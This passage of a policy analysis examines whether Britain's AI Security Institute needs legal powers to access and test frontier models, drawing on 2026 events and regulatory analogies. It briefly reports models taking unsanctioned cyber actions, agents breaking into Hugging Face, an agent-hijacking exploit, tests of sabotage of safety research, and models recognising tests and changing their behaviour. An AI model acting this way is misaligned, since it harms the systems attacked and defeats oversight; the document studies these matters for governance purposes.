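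Later cooperation is harder to measure because ministers would not always say which models AISI had received. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

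Ministers said more about access that summer. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 8 July Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" recently produced by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not know whether the same was true of the first generation of models, and his claim did not cover xAI or Meta.

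Access went from patchy in 2024 to nearly complete for three leading companies in mid-2026, without a law requiring it. Labour's promised bill may have helped at first, since companies could hope that cooperating would make legislation look unnecessary. But the three companies kept sharing models after the bill had come to look unlikely, which suggests they had other reasons too.

### How Washington interrupted British testing

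In June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. By 8 July Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, had described American delays to Britain's access "in recent weeks", and Narayan did not contest this. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access, according to a Russian-language summary, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

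On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, but it gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

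The restriction to American users could not by itself explain the decision. Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had tested Mythos 5, which had also gone only to selected American organisations. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but they had no confirmation.

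In a letter to Byrne that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This was a more modest claim than Narayan's in July. Anthropic had presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the fields that concern AISI most.

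A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to secure American systems against each new model before foreign partners received it.

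*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official described US review before UK testing as "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless American officials had finished their own tests first each time.

Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether AISI missed these too. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

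The request was only about who would test first. But companies don't delay launches to give AISI more time, so if it has to go second, it may lose the chance to test before release. If a model is ready four weeks before launch and American officials spend three of them testing it, AISI has one week, which is enough for its automated tests and little else.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners, with no public release date (Khaleej Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026).

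Narayan credited several weeks of talks with the American government and the companies. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, some took place at the United Nations and others at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had gathered leading AI developers. The announcement left it unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Britain regained access about six weeks after the Mythos 5.1 launch, through diplomacy, without a new law. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic held the model back for commercial reasons, although the company has not explained its decision.

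### When a legal right to a model would help

A legal right to demand access to models would be most useful against a company that could share a model but chooses not to, as some did in 2024. The company would face a penalty instead of minor embarrassment. Developers that already cooperate would also benefit, because rivals could no longer save time by skipping the tests.

A legal right of access would have done much less in September 2026. If Washington forbids an American company to share a model and London requires it to, the company will almost certainly obey Washington, which can block its exports. Britain would then be fining the company for following US government orders.

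A British law might still have helped a little. The reports describe a request from the White House, not an order, so a company with a legal duty in Britain would have had a reason to resist it. But American officials could then have turned the request into an order, as they had done with export controls in June. A duty on companies to tell the British government promptly when they withhold a model, and why, might have been more useful. It would have saved British officials weeks of guessing about Mythos 5.1, if Washington had let Anthropic answer.

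An agreement between governments would deal with the cause more directly, but Britain already had a similar one. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not prevent the White House's request.

AISI does not need anyone's permission to test a model whose weights are already public. In July 2026, it published a joint evaluation with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Testers can also run experiments on open models that many companies would not allow on closed ones. In October, AISI's researchers reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models made them safer, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect.

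AISI normally receives open models at the same time as everyone else, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A British legal power to require access would not let AISI test a model from a developer in China before the weights were published. But it could matter a great deal for a developer with British operations that planned to publish a model's weights, because a test before release would be the last chance to prevent harm.

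Open models also make early access to closed ones more valuable. AISI reported in July 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a closed American model therefore gives Britain some warning of what anyone may be able to download half a year later, and AISI loses part of that warning whenever it doesn't get to test a model.

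Models that a company uses only for its own work are the hardest for testers to reach, because voluntary testing is organised around release dates and these models have none. Burnham's November warning was largely about such models. According to 10 Downing Street, he feared that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all", and that change would begin inside the companies' laboratories.

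Companies have voluntarily let AISI see some of this work, but they choose what to show. AISI staff have attacked the systems that companies use to monitor AI agents internally, and have tested whether models would sabotage safety research.

A legal power to demand access would help with internal models only if the testers knew which models to ask for, so Parliament would also have to require developers to notify the government when they trained a model above some threshold. If a company trained and used a model entirely in California and sold nothing in Britain that depended on it, Parliament would have to attach this duty to the company's other British business, and the American government might well object.

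Incident reports can reveal some of what testers miss, but only after something has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reports the EU requires matter most where regulators know little about a model, though the duty depends heavily on how the EU defines a serious incident.

### What Britain could threaten

An access law would need a penalty that companies cared about. No British-owned developer rivals OpenAI or Anthropic, so Britain's penalty would have to matter to foreign companies.

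The strongest measure would be to bar a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had received it. The company would lose British customers, but British businesses would lose the model, as Reynolds fears. The EU can take this risk more easily because its market is several times larger. A sales ban also would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack a British hospital.

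Ministers could instead refuse to buy from developers that withhold models from testing. This would hurt companies less than a sales ban, and it could also deprive the government of tools it needs against AI-assisted attacks. By October 2026, two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and Narayan wants to extend the work.

Fines on a local subsidiary are easier to collect, but an American developer's London office may not hold the model and so may be unable to hand it over. If Parliament based the fine on British revenue, it could be small compared with the value of launching early. Britain could base the maximum fine on worldwide turnover, as the EU does, but a company with few assets in the country would pay a very large fine only if it wanted to keep trading there.

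Ministers could also ask for access to models in return for the benefits of the government's AI growth zones, which speed up planning permission for data centres and give them cheaper electricity. At the July hearing, Byrne mentioned the argument that American companies benefit greatly from the zones. But Narayan called the zones "foundational" to Britain's own plans, so companies might not believe a threat to withdraw the benefits.

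His wider strategy is to secure enough of the technology Britain needs, buy it from more than one supplier and build some parts at home. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that a country with leverage had to be "an indispensable partner". AISI's expertise gives developers a reason to keep working with Britain. Having several suppliers helps less with testing, because the White House could ask two of AISI's three main partners at once to withhold their models.

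### Receiving a model and testing it well

A law could guarantee testers early access to every model, but they would still learn little without enough time and a suitable test prepared in advance. AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra then needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into it. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so AISI will need a harder test to tell future models apart.

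Testers also need to run the model for long enough. Evaluations usually cap how much computing an AI agent can use, and an agent that fails under the cap may succeed with more. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that raising the cap changed both models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A company that gives access could therefore make its model look weaker than it is by limiting how much testers can use it.

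Time also lets testers correct their first impressions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped the testers understand how the system worked. They later found two security flaws in the released version and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A tester with only a few days might have reported the flaws as harmless.

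Companies have voluntarily given AISI versions of their models that ordinary customers can't get. For Zero Energy, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that behaved badly in AISI's July tests were also not on sale (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026).

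The table compares what British testers get by agreement with what the Commission can demand.

| What testers need | British voluntary access | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company can refuse, or its government can intervene | The Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses; its right to unreleased models is disputed |
| Time | Depends on the launch date; some tests have produced only interim results | Testing can continue after release, but developers need not wait for it before launching |
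| Tools | Versions without safeguards, where the company agrees | Model weights, the same access as employees, and no logging of tests |
| Information | Internal documents and conversations with engineers, where the company agrees | Documents on demand, with fines for withholding them; engineers' time is not listed as a form of access |

The EU's rules are stronger on paper for almost every item, but the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation. AISI has already used most of the items in the voluntary column. Neither system guarantees a minimum testing period before release. A British law could add one by requiring developers to deliver a model a fixed number of days before launch, with a new period if they changed it substantially.

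### What would show that consent is enough

On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Dame Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether he was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The public cannot judge well whether voluntary commitments are sufficient without better records.

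The most useful record would be an annual list of the frontier models available in Britain. For each model, the government would state whether AISI had access before release, how many days it had for testing, whether it could switch off the safeguards and whether it finished its tests. The list need not include test results, so it would not help attackers. It would also include the refusals that MPs wanted the government to publish in 2024.

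*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI companies decide access case by case and that the industry needs shared standards for who gets it, how and when. An annual list would be easier to interpret if developers agreed on such standards first.

If the list showed that every leading developer, including xAI and Meta, had shared nearly all its major models for two years, with enough time for AISI's heavier tests, there would be little reason to require access by law. The case for a law would be much stronger if a company withheld a model without any government asking it to, or if AISI regularly ran out of time to test. Even a good record would not protect Britain from another American request, and it would omit models never released outside the company unless developers reported those too.

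How companies react to bad results would be particularly informative, because companies have little reason to stop cooperating when the results are good. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Two months later AISI published tests of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the cyber safeguards off. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that the criticism did not end OpenAI's cooperation.

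Anthropic's motive is less clear. AISI disclosed Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in early August, and Anthropic withheld the next version of Mythos four weeks later. The White House's request is a more likely reason than the bad publicity, since Anthropic gave the model to nobody outside the United States. But only Anthropic and the American government know whether the publicity played any part, and British law gives AISI no right to an answer.

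## Whether legal powers make an institute more or less independent

A testing institute is independent if it can report a bad result without retaliation. Companies can retaliate by withholding their next model or telling the testers less, and ministers by dismissing the institute's head, cutting its budget or forbidding it to publish. A law that protects the institute from companies may not protect it from ministers, and it could even give ministers a stronger reason to interfere.

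### Candour and timidity

Defenses of voluntary testing, such as the Tony Blair Institute's joint paper, predict that companies will be less open with testers who can punish them. Individual employees may be less open too. For example, an engineer who knows that a safeguard tends to fail in very long conversations might mention it to an adviser who can help her fix it. If she were talking to an inspector, a company lawyer would probably be on the call, and she would answer only the inspector's questions.

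The opposite argument is that testers who rely on companies' goodwill have to avoid annoying them. An AISI researcher who finds an embarrassing weakness knows that the company is free to withhold its next model. Even without a threat, the researcher may use milder wording or agree that the finding is too preliminary to publish. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that safety evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic that same day, on the use of AI in public services.

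In 2026 AISI published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, which counts against the crudest version of this charge. But readers can't tell whether AISI softened a report before publishing it, so the published reports can't settle the question. Other industries have tried most of the possible arrangements for much longer.

### Nuclear power: separating regulation from promotion

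From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the early 1970s, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. The commission held long public hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973. Engineers from its own laboratories voiced doubts about the proposed safety rules, and some said officials had discouraged them from speaking up.

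Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power.

Congress separated regulation from promotion, so the split is not a precedent for keeping AI testing away from regulation. The engineers in Idaho had been in trouble because their employer wanted reactors built. The same act addressed this by giving the new regulator its own research office, so that it could check the industry's safety claims.

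The commission's conflict of interest closely resembles the one in AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving it elsewhere partly for that reason. In Britain, Narayan promotes the government's AI growth zones and also speaks for AISI in Parliament. The technical work is less similar, because the commission had helped develop the reactors it regulated, whereas AISI and CAISI have no frontier models of their own to defend.

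### Aviation: investigators who cannot punish

When Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent in 1974, it gave the board the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, but not to fine a manufacturer over a defect or ground an aircraft. The board makes recommendations, and the transport department must answer each one in writing within 90 days. Congress also barred lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping the board.

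Manufacturers take part in the board's investigations because nobody else knows their aircraft as well. The board relies on their help but is still willing to confront them. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had not named the employees who worked on that part of the aircraft. Boeing supplied a list soon afterwards. In June the board stopped sharing information about the investigation with Boeing because one of its executives had discussed it with reporters.

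An AI institute with access power but no stop power would have much the same legal position as the board. But the board arrives after an accident, when a company that refused to help would look guilty, whereas an AI tester usually arrives before a release, when nothing has gone wrong and a refusal attracts little attention. The comparison with the board therefore fits an investigation of something like the break-in at Hugging Face better than it fits the testing of a new model.

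Aviation also provides the best evidence that enforcement makes people less candid. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection.

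This supports the claim about candour, but it only partly applies to AI testing. Many thousands of pilots fly, so a report without a name can be anonymous. A report about a dangerous ability in an unreleased frontier model would narrow the source to about five companies. NASA's scheme would work better for individual employees who saw a model escape its test environment and were afraid to say so.

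It also depends on the regulator. The FAA promised not to use NASA's reports against pilots, and the promise matters to them only because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. If AISI made British developers the same promise today, they would gain nothing, since no regulator could punish them anyway.

### Medicines: assessing and deciding in one body

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency both assess new drugs with their own scientists and decide whether companies may sell them. Drug companies give the agencies large amounts of trial data because they cannot sell a drug without approval, so the power to refuse approval has not left the assessors short of evidence.

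However, the law can more easily make a company hand over documents than make it be frank. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the United States to several offences, including failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA, and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the wider case. A company that hides a bad result from a medicines regulator can at least be prosecuted, but a developer that hid one from AISI would have broken no rule about testing.

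Enforcement power has not made the FDA financially independent of the industry. Company fees pay for more than half of its work on new drugs, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it depends on companies less for money than the FDA does, but its testing is voluntary, so it depends on them more for access.

Medicines approval is the closest of these cases to a system that tests AI models before release and can block them. The main difference is that drug assessors inherited decades of agreed methods for running a trial, while AI testers are still inventing theirs. A drug also stays the same after approval, but a developer can alter a model every few weeks.

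In the European Union, by contrast, scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a drug and recommend a decision, which the Commission formally takes. This separation gives the scientists some distance from politics, and the Commission still normally follows their recommendation. The Commons committee wants a similar arrangement for AISI and a new regulator.

### Health data: an adviser and a regulator

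The joint paper's preferred model for AISI is Britain's National Data Guardian, which advises the health service on how to use patients' confidential information. The Data Guardian's best-known intervention involved an AI company.

The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injuries. In February 2017 Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust that it had relied on an inappropriate legal basis, but she could not order it to act. That July the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the trust had broken that law and required changes.

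Caldicott was willing to criticise even though she had no legal powers and Parliament did not pass the act that put her post into law until 2018. But her criticism had consequences mainly because a regulator, the Information Commissioner, looked at the same facts and reached its own conclusion. AISI has no equivalent regulator for frontier models.

Caldicott's case is less like AI testing when it comes to access. She was judging a hospital's reasons for sharing records, which the hospital had to explain to her and to the Commissioner. She did not need a company to lend her an unreleased product.

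The cases support the candour argument less than its defenders suggest. Fear of punishment clearly discourages individuals from confessing mistakes. It has done much less to stop companies from supplying evidence that the law requires, and investigators with subpoenas have worked with manufacturers for half a century. This favours giving an institute a legal right of access, with limits on how a regulator may use what the institute learns. The argument against letting the same testers impose fines is stronger than the argument against a right of access.

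### What happened to CAISI in 2026

The American institute had no power over companies in 2026, but politicians still intervened in its leadership. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, some people in the administration linked his removal to the administration's feud with the company.

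A Commerce Department official gave a blander account, telling Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Neither account suggests that he did anything wrong in the job.

His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

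In May the Commerce Department took down the web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The White House had told CAISI to remove it while officials finished an executive order on AI. The agreements apparently continued.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, directing the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

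There is a serious case for some secrecy, because an exact account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. AISI withholds such details too. But the instruction covered CAISI's public assessments in general. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He accepted that the National Security Agency's expertise was vital, but pointed out that CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which let American businesses avoid them. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

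OpenAI also defended CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. This is reassuring about the quality of CAISI's work, but it also meant CAISI was relying on a company it tests to argue for its survival. A secure budget would reduce that dependence.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

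Some people think the change could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy and civil rights. He cited the leadership of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October. The Director of National Intelligence runs it with officials including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

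No evidence has emerged that anyone changed the result of a CAISI test. The harm so far is that outsiders can't check whether this has happened. If a CAISI evaluation showed that a model from a company friendly to the White House was dangerous, the people deciding whether to publish the result would have the most reason to withhold it.

### How Britain has treated AISI

British ministers have also changed their institute without asking the legislature. When they renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious security risks. They announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory at the same time. Khlaaf worried that, under a security label, officials might check military AI systems only superficially and clear them too early.

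The renaming of the American institute four months later came with harsher language, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role stayed more or less the same. A new name is therefore poor evidence of interference. In Britain, the narrower remit mattered more than the new name, because a minister had decided that the government's testers would stop looking for a kind of harm.

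AISI's place in government changed again in July 2026, when Burnham decided to break up the science department. AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, which shares responsibility for AI with a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Dunlop thought splitting responsibility for AI would make coordination harder, and noted that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included.

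The move also brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was already AI adviser to the previous Prime Minister. This looks similar to the White House's plan for CAISI's senior staff, and it could cause the same problem if a Prime Minister wanted to keep bad news quiet. That hasn't happened so far. AISI published critical findings about leading American models through the summer and autumn, after the move, and Burnham used its warnings in public.

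Civil service law may explain part of the difference. British civil servants must by law be hired on merit, and their code of conduct forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers. So a minister would find it harder than the White House did to remove a tester because of where they used to work. But the code does not require anyone to publish, and it would not stop a minister from ending AISI's research on a subject or closing the institute.

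### What a statute protects

A government can easily end a body that has no statute, as happened to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. The Biden administration created the board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major hacking incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It had no power to demand evidence and relied on companies to cooperate, but this did not stop it from publishing a damning report on Microsoft in 2024, which found that the company could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts.

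On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security signed a memo dismissing the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. According to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), the memo gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason for the dismissals and invited the members to reapply. By mid-2026 the board had been unable to resume its work.

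The memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so it isn't evidence that anyone wanted to stop that particular investigation, but it still ended it. By contrast, after Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, in May 2025, the board kept investigating crashes because an act of Congress required it to.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the advisory body that never received its promised independence, declined more slowly, without the government having to abolish it. Its outside advisory board ended in 2023, and in 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science department. Labour has not fulfilled its promise to put AISI on a statutory footing, so the same could happen to AISI.

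An American statute for CAISI is closer, though still some way off. The House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the institute within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with no regulatory or enforcement power. Transformer argued that putting CAISI into law would at least help insulate it from political influence. Judging by what happened in 2026, the committee's text would have helped less than that argument suggests.

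| What happened in 2026 | What the committee's text would have changed |
|---|---|
| The White House removed the director after four days | Nothing. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limits on dismissal |
| The Commerce Department took details of testing agreements offline | Nothing. The text does not require the institute to publish its agreements |
| Officials stopped CAISI from publishing assessments | Little. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to |
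| A White House memo on AI threats named security officials and left out CAISI | Something. The director would have to be part of any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies |
| CAISI staff came under White House direction | Little. The institute would stay in NIST, but its staff could still take instructions from the White House |

The act would mainly protect the institute from abolition, and only temporarily, because the institute's legal basis would end five years after the act became law unless Congress renewed it. Congress could also provide less than the $20 million a year that the act would authorise. In committee, Obernolte withdrew amendments that would have raised that figure to $100 million and removed the cap of 15 on the technical experts the institute could hire at higher salaries.

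The act would give companies more protection than it gives the testers. Information that a company supplied for an evaluation could not become public without the company's consent. No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities, as in the June draft of the licensing bill. If a developer gave CAISI internal results showing that its model could help make a nerve agent, officials seemingly could not use those results to restrict the model. NASA's scheme for pilots is narrower, since it excludes crimes and accidents.

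A separate Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also put CAISI into law. CAISI would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies provide voluntarily, so the bill would not give it a right of access either.

### When legal powers cost an institute its protection

American lawmakers who want a stronger statute now face a constitutional limit. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in Trump v. Slaughter, that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of many independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably applies to any commission that issues binding rules,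 judges cases or sues companies on the government's behalf. On the same day the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

The ruling weakens ControlAI's proposal for an independent American AI regulator, because a president who disliked a decision to block a model could dismiss the commissioners who voted for it. The leaders of an institute that only tested and advised would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, since they would not exercise power over private companies. Even that is uncertain, because the Court declared anything left of the 1935 precedent overruled. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect officials whom a department head appoints, as the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director.

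In the United States, the more legal power an institute has over companies, the less the law can protect its leaders from the president. Legal power also gives politicians more reason to intervene. In December 2011 the Health Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the agency on a drug approval. A federal judge reversed the restriction in 2013 and called it politically motivated. But the FDA's formal decision had left a record that a court could examine, whereas there is nothing to take to court if officials suppress advice before anyone sees it.

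Congress can still make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a vote, and decisions that need support from both parties. It also notes that the Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must do their work, and a duty to publish could be one of those rules. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days, unless a named official told Congress in writing why secrecy was necessary. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would also have to publish.

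Parliament has more freedom, and it has already created a body of this kind. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which Parliament established in law in 2011, forecasts the public finances and has no power over anyone's spending. The law requires it to publish its forecasts and entitles it to information from the government, and the Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs. The equivalent for AISI would be a legal duty to publish and a director whom ministers could not remove on their own.

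Even this has limits. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking the Office for a forecast. Markets reacted badly, and in 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the Office could assess major announcements whether or not the Chancellor asked. The equivalent protection for AISI would be a right to choose which models it tests, because a minister who could not suppress a report might still prevent the test.

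## Whether test results are reliable enough to trigger legal consequences

A law could require AISI to publish every result and bar ministers from any role in its tests. A regulator that wanted to delay a model's release because of a result would still have to show that the result was right, and the company would look hard for mistakes in it.

### What a test can establish

When a model completes a dangerous task, testers learn that it can do so with the tools, time and computing power they gave it. When it fails, they learn much less, because someone with better tools might have got it to succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion). Tests measure performance, so a result gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

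AISI words its findings accordingly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

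In April, the same model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems along the way. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower within weeks, so it would have been a mistake for a law to treat the April failure as proof of safety.

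AISI runs these tests with the developer's safeguards switched off. The results describe what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. What an ordinary customer could do with it is a different legal question. Evaluations before release also do not always predict a model's real-world behaviour, as CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) noted. Models increasingly recognise tests and can change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

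### Research findings and legal findings

Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Researchers should be free to correct themselves like this, but if a regulation had relied on the first estimate, a company's lawyers could have cited the revision as evidence that AISI's methods were unreliable.

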